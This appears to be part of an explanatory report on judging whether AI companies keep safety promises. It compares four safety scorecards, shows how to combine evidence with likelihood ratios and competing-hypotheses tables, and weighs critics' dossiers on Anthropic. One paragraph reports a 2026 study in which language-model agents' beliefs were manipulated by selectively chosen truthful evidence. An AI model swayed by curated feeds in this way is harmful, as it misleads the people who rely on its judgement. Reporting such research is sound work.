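The Future of Life Institute relied more on judgement. It gave seven outside experts a file of evidence on each company and asked them to award letter grades in the areas they knew. The indicators within each area had no fixed weights, so one reviewer could focus on lawsuits and another on benchmarks. The Institute published the averages and some of the reviewers' comments but kept their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means that the reviewers all thought the company was mediocre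 or that they were split between high and low grades.

### Combining the scores

Wang and colleagues counted every indicator equally, so public reporting, which has seven indicators, counted for more than rewards for finding flaws, which has two. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, though Apple had signed the commitments a year after the first companies and had less time to publish anything. Google scored 77% and Microsoft 73%, but if each of the eight commitments counted equally, Microsoft would lead by 74% to 72%.

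SaferAI's scorecard has four parts, each worth a quarter of the total. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, and the Emirati company G42 came third with 24%. Cohere was last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Anthropic led only because of governance, where it scored 49% and OpenAI scored 35%. If governance counted for less than about 19% of the total and the other parts shared the rest equally, OpenAI would be first.

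SaferAI measured these low percentages against a standard that no AI company yet meets. Even a company that copied the best provision on every criterion from the other frameworks would score only 54%. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in an industry so new to risk management.

The Future of Life Institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each of six areas, then averaged the six results with equal weight. On its scale, an A+ is worth 4.3 points and an F is worth 0. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The Transparency Index adds up points to a maximum of 100, and its scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney.

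| Company | White House promises (Wang and colleagues) | Transparency (Wan and colleagues) | Safety framework (SaferAI) | Safety in general (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 46 | 34% | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 83% | 35 | 33% | C (2.28) |
| Google | 77% | 41 | 20% | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 67% | 31 | 21% | D+ (1.32) |
| Amazon | 67% | 39 | 18% | not graded |
| Microsoft | 73% | not graded | 18% | not graded |
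| IBM | 53% | 95 | not graded | not graded |
| xAI | not graded | 14 | 16% | F (0.65) |

All four teams add or average scores, so a company can make up for a serious failure with good marks elsewhere. Grading each company by its worst score (a weakest-link rule) would prevent this.

An analyst who wants to quote a score should also check it against the detailed tables. Wang's abstract gives an average score of 17% for protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model), and the introduction lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero. The paper's table gives Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 23%. The Future of Life Institute's table gives OpenAI a C, while the text gives it a C+. The C fits the published scale, because OpenAI's score is below the 2.3 needed for a C+.

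### When there is no evidence

Three of the teams give a company zero if they find no evidence for an indicator. This is fair in the Transparency Index, which measures disclosure, and reasonable for SaferAI, since a framework is supposed to tell outsiders what the company will do. The researchers acknowledge that they may underrate a company that has good internal practices but describes them in little detail.

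The convention is harder to defend in the White House study, because a company can keep a promise without publishing proof. If a share *q* of companies do what an indicator describes, and a share *d* of those publish enough to show it, the average score will be about *q* × *d*. An analyst who sees only a score of 17% can't tell whether 17% of companies protect their model weights and all of them say so, or 68% protect them and a quarter of those say so.

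Wang and colleagues admit that only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything, and that describing how a company guards its model weights might help a thief. They still defend giving a zero when a company has published no evidence, because the promises were public and prominent and the companies had said they supported transparency. They also point out that each of the three indicators on model weights had been met by at least one company, so the others could probably reveal something without making theft easier.

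Scoring indicators without evidence as zero is better than leaving them out, which would let a company publish only its single best practice and score 100%. Zero scores give companies a reason to publish, but they don't prove that a company broke its promise.

Later evidence suggests that some of these zeros went to companies that had protections but had not disclosed them. Wan and colleagues found that 8 of their 13 companies disclosed how they prevent the theft of model weights, and attributed the improvement over Wang's result to new disclosures that their index had prompted. The two studies covered different companies, and some may have improved their security in the meantime, so comparing them cannot show how many of Wang's zeros were wrong about the companies' actual practices.

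The White House study, by contrast, gives full credit for an indicator that doesn't apply. A company that makes no audio or image models has no such output to watermark, but it still gets all four points for watermarking, as many as Apple earned in the entire study. This rule is why watermarking has the highest average of any commitment, at 92%.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor strategy and implementation, so it avoided some subjects, including how much companies spend on protecting model weights. Its reviewers still disagreed about how to treat missing evidence. When they assessed governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that there were also no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies.

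All three companies got an F for governance. xAI's F for current harms looks the same in the table, but reviewers based it largely on reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors. An analyst should treat a grade based on reported harm very differently from one based on a lack of public information.

Chinese companies may publish fewer voluntary promises because the state sets more of the rules, and the Institute gave its reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation that explained this. Z.ai and Alibaba still got only a D-, and the Institute attributed even that grade largely to China's regulatory environment rather than to the companies' own initiative.

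### Why the rankings differ

Investors have a similar problem with agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six of these agencies. According to *The Price of Greenwashing* (2026), the correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 would mean their scores rose and fell together perfectly. *Investigate The ESG Score Methodology* (2023) gives a correlation of 0.99 for the credit ratings of Moody's and S&P. Credit ratings have an advantage because everyone eventually finds out whether a borrower has paid.

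Berg and colleagues divided the disagreement into three sources. Scope is which subjects a rater includes, measurement is how the rater assesses each subject, and weight is how much each subject counts. Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%.

Four AI scorecards and a handful of companies are too few to repeat this calculation reliably, but the table gives a rough idea. Eight companies appear in both Wang's study and SaferAI's, and their scores correlate at about 0.85. Both teams ask about safety promises, though one looks for proof of what companies have done and the other reads what they say they will do. For the six companies in both Wang's study and the Transparency Index, the correlation is about −0.7. That negative result comes almost entirely from IBM, and without it the correlation is about 0.4.

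IBM outscored Anthropic mainly because of what the Transparency Index covers. The index gives a third of its points for information about how a company built its model, including training data, computing power, energy and cost. IBM got all 34 of these points and Anthropic got at most 3, which accounts for at least 31 points of the 49-point gap. A researcher who wants to know what went into a model should care about this a great deal, but it gives the analyst little reason to expect IBM to treat an auditor better than Anthropic would.

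A company's grade can depend heavily on what a scorecard measures, as whistleblowing shows. SaferAI gave xAI 75% and OpenAI 25% for encouraging staff to speak up, because xAI's framework promised to protect whistleblowers, while OpenAI's mentioned a policy without ruling out retaliation. The Future of Life Institute looked beyond the frameworks and found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. It gave OpenAI a C and xAI an F for governance as a whole. An analyst who relied on either scorecard alone could misjudge where an employee could more safely speak up.

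Weights matter less than measurement, as Berg and colleagues found for ESG ratings. Changing the weights can reverse the order of Google and Microsoft, or of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose scores were already close. No reasonable change would put Cohere ahead of Anthropic. In the Future of Life Institute's index, however, outsiders can't separate the effect of weights from that of measurement, because each reviewer decided privately what mattered most.

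Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which an agency's overall opinion of a company influences its scores on particular subjects. Expert reviewers who already admire or distrust an AI company could easily make the same mistake, and no one can check because the Institute keeps individual grades confidential. Wang's scorers had less room for this bias because they had to find a quotation for every mark.

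Agreement between AI scorecards is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of them share researchers or evidence. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the White House study and the Transparency Index. The Future of Life Institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators for its section on frameworks and used some of the same evidence, though its own reviewers set the grades. SaferAI also helped G42 write the framework that SaferAI ranked third. It disclosed this and published its reasoning, so readers can check whether it graded G42 too generously.

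### Did companies become less transparent?

The average score in the Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, and Wan and colleagues conclude that earlier progress had deteriorated. But only 9 of the 100 indicators in 2025 were the same as before, while 36 were altered versions of old ones and 55 were new. The researchers deliberately made some points harder to earn. In 2024 a company could get credit for a vague description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

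The 2025 edition also changed which companies it graded, adding xAI, Midjourney, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which all scored well below the old average. The paper gives enough figures to work out both years' scores for eight of the nine companies that appear in both editions. Their average fell from about 53 to about 47, a much smaller drop than in the overall average.

Within that group, IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72, while Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. Mistral's score fell partly because anyone could download its 2024 flagship model but not its 2025 one.

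The clearest evidence of a real decline comes from questions that stayed the same. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named none in 2025. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 and then stopped. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but none for Llama 4. These cases show that several companies became more secretive, but the 17-point fall greatly overstates how much the same companies changed.

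### Can a company raise its score by publishing more?

In the summer of 2025, Wan and colleagues sent every company its draft scores for the Transparency Index and let it respond. Companies corrected or added to their disclosures on an average of 19 indicators. The average score rose by 9.7 points, nearly a quarter of the final average, and AI21 Labs gained 19 points. A few of the changes came from the team applying its rules more consistently, but most came from what companies told it. The models were already on sale, so the higher scores could not reflect changes in how they had been trained.

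Companies that wrote their own reports also scored about twice as high as those whose reports the team wrote. Greater openness in general probably explains only part of this gap. Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six indicators that depend on something anyone can find, such as published code or terms of use. On these, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points out of 6, only about 30% more than the others' 3.5.

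The index is meant to encourage disclosure, so it would be unfair to call it cheating when a company raises its transparency score by disclosing more. Treating the score as evidence of good conduct is a mistake, though. IBM closely followed the format of the sample answers the team had sent out, which made its disclosures easier to assess but doesn't make the company any safer.

In the White House study, a company could gain a point just by publishing a good policy it already had, and it could not lose a point for bad conduct. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They say they ignored contradictory behaviour to apply the same baseline to every company. But publication alone was not enough to earn a point. They rejected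 Meta's claim to have shared safety information with other companies because Meta had only released documents to the public, and they gave Salesforce nothing for a reward programme that didn't clearly cover its AI systems.

A company can improve its score with SaferAI by making bolder promises, whether or not it keeps them. xAI promised in its framework to share its test results, but released Grok 4 without a system card. On 16 of SaferAI's 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five leading developers. The researchers suggest that companies with less capable models may find it easier to write ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. California's fines for breaking a framework should discourage large developers from making promises they won't keep.

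A single official scorecard would probably make the problem worse. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings because a standard measure would be "prone to be manipulated by firms" and would discourage research into better ones. They still think the existing ratings contain useful information. The same is probably true of AI scorecards, provided the analyst checks which indicators improved and whether the company had to do more than publish a document to improve them.

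Publishing more is less likely to help a company's grade from the Future of Life Institute, whose reviewers also see lawsuits and press reports, and it can even hurt the company. OpenAI was the only company to disclose when external testing took place relative to its internal use of a model. It said that outsiders finished testing only after a period of broad use inside the company. The Future of Life Institute then told OpenAI to assess these risks before broad internal use. The other companies avoided this criticism because they did not disclose when their tests took place.

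## How should separate facts be combined into one judgement?

The analyst now has scores, filings, test results and press reports. None of them settles whether the company will give its outside auditor enough time, but each should change her opinion a little. To reach a verdict, she has to decide how much each fact should change it and avoid counting the same fact twice.

### Mosaics in finance and intelligence

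Investment analysts call a conclusion built from many small facts a mosaic. The CFA Institute's *Standard II(A) Material Nonpublic Information* (2024) forbids investment professionals to act on unpublished facts that would probably move a share price. But they may combine public facts with unpublished ones that are too minor to matter alone, and act on the result, even if the same conclusion would have been inside information had the company told them. In one of the Institute's examples, an analyst reads furniture makers' accounts, visits their operations and asks designers and retailers what is popular. He works out that one company spent heavily on designs the public no longer wants, so he expects its earnings to fall and recommends selling.

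The Institute tells analysts to save and document all their research. These records help prove that an analyst didn't use a leak, but they don't show whether the conclusion was right. In finance, analysts can usually check that against the next earnings report, but nobody publishes a similar regular measure of whether AI companies keep their promises.

Intelligence analysts also work from incomplete information, often about people who are trying to mislead them, and they may wait years to learn whether they were right. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a book based on articles he wrote for the CIA between 1978 and 1986, Richards Heuer therefore considered a written argument for a judgement incomplete unless it also discussed the alternatives and why the analyst had rejected them. Someone judging an AI company needs to do both, because a collection of damning news reports may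 fit several explanations equally well.

### Multiplying the odds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), an article on using probability to weigh evidence in court, gives the rule in its simplest form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 50% is odds of 1 and 75% is odds of 3. Prior odds are the odds before the analyst considers a fact, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the fact if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. A ratio above 1 supports the first hypothesis, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 changes nothing. If several facts are independent, the analyst multiplies the prior odds by each fact's ratio to get the posterior odds.

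Suppose an analyst wants to judge whether a company keeps its promises or drops them when keeping them is against its interests. She starts with even odds. For each fact, she imagines 100 companies of each kind and estimates how many would have done the same thing. The figures in this example are invented.

| Fact | Companies that keep costly promises | Companies that don't | Likelihood ratio | Odds so far | Probability so far |
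|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | | 1 | 50% |
| Publishes a detailed safety framework | 60 in 100 | 50 in 100 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 55% |
| Withdraws a pledge | 20 in 100 | 60 in 100 | 1/3 | 0.4 | 29% |
| Pays for outside review | 45 in 100 | 30 in 100 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 38% |
| Lobbies against a safety bill | 35 in 100 | 50 in 100 | 0.7 | 0.42 | 30% |

The framework is only weak evidence in the company's favor, because California already requires large developers to publish one, and only the amount of detail is voluntary. The withdrawn pledge affects the final probability most. That probability would be 46% if the pledge's ratio were 2/3 and 17% if it were 1/6, so the analyst should spend most of her remaining time on the pledge.

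If 20 in 100 promise-keeping companies withdraw a pledge, as in the table, that doesn't mean a company that withdraws one has a 20% chance of being a promise-keeper. Lawyers call this mistake the prosecutor's fallacy. The chance also depends on the analyst's starting estimate. Based on the withdrawn pledge alone, it is 25% if the analyst started at 50%, and 57% if the analyst started at 80%.

She must also allow for doubts about her source. Suppose she knows about the withdrawal only from a news story with unnamed sources, and the newspaper would run such a story 90% of the time if the company had withdrawn the pledge and 10% of the time if it hadn't. She would then expect to see such a story for 26% of promise-keepers and 58% of the others. The ratio becomes about 0.45 instead of 1/3, and the final probability rises to 36%.

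### Three stories about one pledge

Suppose three newspapers cover the withdrawn pledge and the analyst enters each story as a separate fact. She then multiplies by 1/3 three times instead of once, so the odds fall to about 0.05 and the probability is about 4% instead of 30%. The two extra stories add no evidence about the company, because newspapers follow each other's coverage.

The ratio for a second fact should be how much more probable that fact is under one hypothesis than the other, *given the facts already counted*. Once one newspaper has reported the withdrawal, others will probably report it whatever kind of company it is, so the ratio for their stories is about 1. A later story should get its own ratio only for new information, such as an email showing that executives planned the withdrawal months earlier.

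Juries have convicted people after hearing calculations that treated related facts as independent. In a 1964 robbery case in Los Angeles, the prosecution multiplied together the supposed frequencies of a beard, a moustache, blond hair, a ponytail, an interracial couple in a car and a yellow convertible. The result was that only one couple in 12 million would have them all, and the jury convicted Janet and Malcolm Collins. The Supreme Court of California reversed the conviction, partly because men with beards are more likely to have moustaches. In Britain, the paediatrician Roy Meadow put the chance of one cot death in a family like Sally Clark's at 1 in 8,543. He squared it to get 1 in 73 million for two, although genes or conditions in the home could make a second death more likely. A jury convicted Clark of murdering her two sons, and she was later cleared on appeal.

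Facts about AI companies are often partly dependent, which is harder to spot than three copies of one story. A company under pressure from a rival may withdraw a pledge and lobby against a bill for the same reason. If the analyst already knows about the withdrawal, the lobbying should surprise her less under either hypothesis. She might raise the lobbying's ratio from 0.7 to 0.9, which would bring the final probability up to 35%. Two scorecards that share indicators are also partly the same evidence. Before multiplying the ratios, she should trace each claim to the event and the original source, and give facts with a common origin a single ratio.

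### Facts that somebody selected

Every fact in a one-sided case can be true. The ratios would give 64% if the company's press office mentioned only the framework and the outside review, and 19% if a critic mentioned only the pledge and the lobbying.

More facts don't solve this if the same person chose them all. Suppose a reliable company breaks 5% of its small promises and an unreliable one breaks 15% (again, invented figures). If the analyst picks one promise at random and finds it was broken, the ratio is 1/3. But a critic who checks forty promises, and publishes a broken one whenever she finds any, would find one at about 87% of reliable companies and nearly all unreliable ones. The ratio for her story is about 0.87, so the story should hardly change anyone's judgement.

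The complete count is much more useful. If the breaches are independent, six broken promises out of forty give a likelihood ratio of about 0.06, which is strong evidence against the company. Two out of forty give a ratio of about 7.6 in its favour, even though a critic who reported only those two could make the company look untrustworthy. Readers of a critic's dossier therefore need to know how many promises the critic checked. The analyst can guard against her own selection bias by listing the promises she will check before she looks up whether any of them were kept.

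Having an AI model do the reading doesn't remove the problem. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) reports testing 14 models for this weakness. Each model read a feed of items and stated a view on the central claim before the researchers showed it their target claim and asked whether the feed supported it. Most of the models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may be harder to mislead. Still, a model that reads only what a company or its critics supply doesn't have the information they left out.

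### Choosing a base rate

The worked example began with even odds only to keep the arithmetic simple. A better starting point is the base rate, which is how common something is among comparable cases. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, blood from a crime scene matches the defendant, and would match 5% of unconnected people by coincidence. If the defendant had a 1% chance of being the source before the test, the match raises that chance to about 17%. Many people would say 95% because they ignore the base rate.

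Lawyers can also make the opposite mistake. In a town of 10,000 where about 500 people would match by coincidence, a defence lawyer might conclude that the test is worthless. But the match has raised the probability that his client is the source from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 500. Someone who dismisses everything an AI company does because "they're all in it for the money" makes the same mistake.

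The hard part is deciding which cases are comparable. Six of the sixteen companies that made the Seoul promise had publicly met every component nine days after the deadline, a base rate of 38%. But publishing a policy is easy. The average score of 53% in the White House study is no better as a comparison, because it partly measured whether companies had published proof. Neither figure measures whether companies keep a promise to let an auditor delay a launch. A good comparison class would contain promises about as hard to keep as that one, and enough of them to give a useful rate, but stricter matching leaves fewer cases.

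Some people would start from how profit-seeking firms usually behave. Building the most capable models takes a huge amount of money from investors and cloud suppliers, who expect a return. Leaders who give up too much revenue may lose funding, staff and computing power to a rival. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, but Microsoft offered jobs to him and his staff, and he was back in charge within days. On this view, leaders' sincerity matters less than outsiders hope, and a company's past conduct is weak evidence of what it will do under greater pressure. Starting from the industry also keeps the analyst from relying on the company's flattering account of itself.

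Others would start from the company's own record, because "profit-seeking firms" is a very broad class. Such firms honor most of their contracts, often because breaking them would be bad for business. The pressures also differ between AI companies. Google can fall back on advertising revenue when it delays a model, while Anthropic and OpenAI depend much more on their models. A general rule about firms would not have predicted that Anthropic would give up a Pentagon contract to keep a limit on military use.

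A company's own record is usually too thin to start from, though. Most AI companies have faced only a few situations where keeping a promise required a serious sacrifice, and they advertise the promises they kept. A sensible compromise is to start from the base rate for the wider class and give the company's record more weight as it gets longer. If the base rate is *b*, the analyst treats it as worth *m* cases, and the company has kept *k* of *n* comparable promises, her estimate is (*m* × *b* + *k*) / (*m* + *n*). With a base rate of 40% worth ten cases, a company that has kept four out of five promises gets 53%. One that has kept forty out of fifty gets 73%, although both have kept 80% of their promises.

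If the withdrawn pledge is already among the *n* promises, the analyst shouldn't multiply by 1/3 for it later, because that would count it twice. She should also check whether her choice of base rate changes the decision. With the four ratios in the example, a base rate of 20% leads to about 10%, and one of 50% leads to 30%. Anyone who needs at least an even chance before relying on the company shouldn't rely on it in either case.

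### Three explanations for a changed policy

The ratio of 1/3 for the withdrawn pledge depends on why the company withdrew it. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his book, Heuer set out an eight-step method for choosing between explanations. He thought most analysts pick the answer they suspect is right, find that the evidence fits, and stop looking, without noticing that the same evidence fits other answers.

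The method begins with a list of all the reasonable hypotheses, preferably drawn up by people with different views. Suppose a company promised to pause development if its models became too dangerous, and has now dropped the promise. The company may never have meant to keep it (deception). Its leaders may have concluded that the promise was a mistake (change of mind). Or investors, rivals or a government may have pushed them into dropping a promise they still thought was right (outside pressure).

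The analyst then lists the evidence, including her own assumptions and anything she would expect to see but doesn't. She makes a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, then judges, row by row, how well each item fits each hypothesis. This company and its evidence are invented too.

| Evidence | Deception | Change of mind | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company published long reasons for the change | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
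| It announced the change three weeks before a launch that the promise might have delayed | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| It had paid a team to prepare for a pause | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| The new policy is looser on every point and stricter on none | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |

The published reasons fit all three hypotheses, so Heuer would have the analyst set them aside. He compared such evidence to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but not with which illness. Anthropic's long explanation for giving up its unilateral pause commitment is useful because readers can challenge it, but a company could write one under any of the three hypotheses. *GroundWork* (2026), which presents an AI-assisted tool for building such tables, describes a similar problem in a comparison of two opposed intelligence forecasts. Apparent support for one forecast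 often came from conditions underlying both.

Next, the analyst works down the columns, looking for evidence against each hypothesis. Heuer thought the most probable hypothesis was the one with the least evidence against it, not the one with the most in its favour. Outside pressure does best here because no items are inconsistent with it, while one is inconsistent with deception and two with a change of mind. She then checks how much this result depends on any single item. If the team preparing for a pause turned out to have spent its time on something else, nothing in the table would count against deception.

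Heuer warned against rejecting deception just because there is no sign of it, since a competent deceiver leaves few signs. He advised analysts tempted to write "there is no evidence that" to ask whether they could realistically expect to see evidence if the hypothesis were true. In 1998, American intelligence agencies reported no indication that India would soon test nuclear weapons, and then India tested them. An AI company that never intended to pause development would look just like one that did intend to, until pausing became expensive.

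The three hypotheses also overlap. Executives under pressure from investors can sincerely come to believe what is convenient, and a company that gives in to pressure may lie about why. Heuer suggested rewording or merging hypotheses when the evidence can't separate them. For the question about the auditor, the analyst can merge deception and outside pressure, because either would be reason to expect trouble in the last weeks before a launch. She would need to keep the two separate if she wanted to know whether to believe the company's statements.

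### Does Heuer's method improve judgement?

After the September 2001 attacks and the intelligence failures over Iraq, a 2004 law required American agencies to use structured techniques. Heuer's is among the best known, but there was little evidence that it worked. The Federation of American Scientists (2006) pointed to a January 2000 paper in which Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, compared the method with less formal approaches and found significant advantages. His experiment was small, and most later results have been less favourable to the method.

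Dhami et al. (2019) studied fifty British intelligence analysts, half of whom had been trained in the method and told to use it. All of them received the same information about a fictional detainee and estimated the probability that he belonged to each of four tribes. The trained group's estimates were off by an average of 26 percentage points and the other group's by 21, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Random guesses would have been off by 33. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but they averaged 177% in the trained group and 154% in the other. The trained analysts were much better at recognising which clues were useful, but this didn't make their estimates more accurate.

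Karvetski and Mandel gave 227 people less reliable evidence, closer to what an outsider has on an AI company. The group using Heuer's method again showed no advantage in the coherence of its probabilities. Otzipka and Volbert (2026) report the most recent test in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*. They asked 159 people with relevant training to act as expert witnesses in a child abuse case, and told them that the defence, the prosecuting side or the court had hired them. Those working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence that undermined the child's statement than those working for the prosecuting side did, and the method made no significant difference. But the comparison group also had to consider alternative explanations, as German courts require, so the experiment tested only what the method's extra structure added.

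The method may even make people too sure of themselves. According to product-on-purpose's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH)*, an online review of the research, Otzipka found in 2025 that law students who used the method became more confident in their judgement of a suspect's guilt, whichever way they leaned, but no more accurate. However, Otzipka and Volbert cite earlier work in which it reduced confirmation bias among people with no experience of intelligence analysis.

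Part of the trouble is that the scoring ranks a hypothesis with four strong points in its favour and one strong objection below one with almost no support and one mild objection. The method also has no step for base rates, so its results diverge from those given by the rule for multiplying odds when some hypotheses start out much more likely than others, as Dhami et al. point out. *Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), in the CIA's own journal, criticises Heuer's approach for attributing failures to psychological bias and neglecting errors of logic.

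The table is still worth making. The National Academies note that structured methods are also meant to improve teamwork and document an analyst's reasoning, and a colleague who disagrees with the table can point to the exact cell. But the analyst shouldn't choose a hypothesis by counting inconsistencies. Heuer suggested replacing the words in each cell with the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis were true. The analyst can then calculate likelihood ratios from these probabilities.

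In the experiment with the fifty analysts, adjusting each person's four probabilities to add up to 100% cut the average error from 23 points to 15, and averaging all fifty people's adjusted answers cut it to 9. Averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount, so much of the gain came from cancelling out extreme answers. But averaging the analysts' answers also put the four tribes in a more accurate order, which averaging random numbers could not do. An analyst with two or three colleagues should ask each of them for an estimate before they discuss the case.

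### Stating confidence, and what would change it

In the worked example, the analyst could write that the company has about a 30% chance of keeping its promise, and that the figure ranges from 17% to 46% depending on how much weight she gives the withdrawn pledge. "The company will probably not keep its promise" would be too vague to be useful, because, as Heuer observed, "probably true" could mean anything from 55% to 85%. She should also give the probability of each explanation for the withdrawal, not just the most likely one, and list the assumptions behind her figures. In his book's closing chapter, *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer recommended asking whether different assumptions would change the conclusion.

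The range matters most to people whose threshold for relying on the promise falls inside it. A pension fund that would lose as much from misplaced trust as from misplaced mistrust needs a probability above 50%, so it should not rely on the promise anywhere in the range. A fund that would lose four times as much from misplaced mistrust as from misplaced trust needs only 20%. It should rely on the promise at 30% but not at 17%, so it has a reason to pay for more research.

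Heuer's last step is to name in advance the events that would change the verdict. The analyst can also write down a likelihood ratio for each event. If the evaluator confirms that it had at least 20 working days before the next launch, she might multiply her starting odds by 3, which would raise her estimate from 30% to 56%. If the company delays the launch because of what the evaluator found, she might multiply the starting odds by 6 and reach 72%. If the evaluator discloses that it got less time than the company had agreed to, she might multiply them by 1/4 and drop to about 10%.

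She should date the note and set a day to review it, such as a month after the next major launch. Heuer advised writing these things down beforehand because people are good at explaining away developments they didn't expect. If the evaluator gets four days and the company offers a plausible excuse, the analyst can compare her reaction with the ratio she chose before hearing the excuse.

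## How have critics built a case from the record, and what are the replies?

Critics have compiled long dossiers on Anthropic and OpenAI, and much of what the analyst reads about broken promises will come from these dossiers. Whoever compiles a dossier collects what they can find about one company and argues for a verdict, so a dossier can go deeper than a scorecard, which uses the same questions for every company. But it is also more likely to leave out evidence that helps the company.

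### The case against Anthropic's promises

In late November 2025 a critic published *Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy*, an essay aimed mainly at the company's staff and recruits. He argued that Anthropic's leaders drop safety promises that make it harder to compete, and that nothing in the company's structure would stop them when it matters most. His evidence ranges from published policies to remarks by people he doesn't name, so some of it deserves far more weight than the rest.

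The best-documented criticisms concern Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In the October 2023 version, Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause in training. Later versions left this out, and the changelog didn't mention it. The 2023 version also promised that Anthropic would define its tests for the next risk level before it trained models at the current one. The company dropped that promise in October 2024 and acknowledged this only in a later changelog, which listed the change under the wrong version. Anyone can check these changes by comparing the versions, but Anthropic didn't tell people who might have been relying on the promises when it removed them.

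The charge about the AI frontier depends much more on memory. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, came away from talking to Amodei believing that Anthropic would not release models more capable than its rivals'. The writer Gwern remembered getting the same impression from a conversation in October 2022. The essay's author adds that Nishad Singh, an early investor and former executive of the crypto exchange FTX, got it too. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and publicly advertised it as better than its peers on most common benchmarks. The alleged promise isn't on the record, and some Anthropic employees said that avoiding such releases had been a rough priority at the time and never a commitment.

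Three people probably didn't arrive at the same misunderstanding independently, though Amodei may have used the same loose wording with all of them. The evidence is good enough to conclude that he left important backers with a reassuring belief that turned out to be false, but it doesn't show whether he lied, spoke vaguely or later changed his mind. Whichever it was, an investor who hears a private assurance from Anthropic should ask for it in writing.

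The items on lobbying mix documents with anonymous testimony. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have made developers of the largest models write and follow safety plans. In a published letter, Anthropic asked legislators to let the state sue only once a catastrophe had happened or was imminent, and to drop a proposed new agency. By the author's count, legislators granted five of its requests in full and three in part, and refused only one. Anthropic's last letter on the bill was mildly favourable, but the company never formally supported it. The author also claims that Anthropic tried to kill the bill and softened only because its staff objected. He doesn't identify his sources for that claim, and the letters don't prove it, because a company that wants a narrower law may still want a law. An Anthropic spokesperson said at the time that the company wanted to refocus the bill on frontier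 safety and avoid rules that couldn't adapt.

Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, warned that the fines in New York's RAISE bill were a real risk to smaller companies, although the draft covered only models trained with more than $100 million of computing power. Clark could reply that a company able to spend that much may still be small next to Google. But most readers would have pictured a startup, so the warning was misleading at best.

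Anthropic also had severance agreements that barred former staff from criticising it and from revealing that they had agreed to this. In July 2024, after an outsider made the agreements public, the company said it would stop enforcing them. Sam McCandlish, another founder, said some of the agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Neel Nanda, who had signed one, said his was explicit. The agreements certainly existed, because the company admitted it. Nanda's account of the wording is direct testimony from someone who had little to gain, and it is hard to reconcile with McCandlish's.

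### A standard, or a list of accusations?

One reader, who disclosed that about two-thirds of his net worth was in OpenAI shares, agreed that Anthropic had done "various shady things" but thought the essay was a poor guide to the company. He objected that it was written to lower trust in Anthropic, not to find out what was going on there. He argued that "untrustworthy" meant little unless the author said whether the comparison was with other AI developers, companies in general or some ideal. He thought a good critique would measure the company against a stated standard of behaviour and examine how much of the gap between its words and actions came from deceit and how much from leaders changing their minds.

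The author asked for specific errors and offered to correct them. He also defended the single word, arguing that a system can have many parts and still be untrustworthy as a whole. He thought employees tended to have a separate explanation for each incident, and he wanted them to look at all the incidents together and ask what kind of company would be most likely to have them. As an example of the problem, his critic cited the essay's description of Anthropic as about as focused on selling products as OpenAI. Readers couldn't tell whether the author knew how each company divided its staff and computing power or had only noticed that both sell things.

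Both had a point. Explaining incidents one at a time can hide a pattern, which is why the previous section included the combination rule. But that rule doesn't work if a reader mistakes guesses for facts. The criticism of the changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy withstands this objection best, because Anthropic set the standard itself by writing the promises and keeping a changelog, and that changelog was incomplete.

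The essay also includes a test for telling deceit from learning. If Anthropic's leaders were learning about a hard subject, the author reasoned, their changes of view should have gone in different directions, like a random walk. Instead, the changes consistently made Anthropic more like its competitors. The test is a good one, but it needs a full list of changes, and the essay listed only bad ones. Honest leaders could also move one way repeatedly if they kept finding that caution had bigger drawbacks than they had expected. Another reader thought a coordinated deception very unlikely in a company full of people who had left OpenAI in protest, and expected something more ordinary, such as well-meaning leaders who describe events in a self-serving way, and tasks that nobody gets round to in a large organisation.

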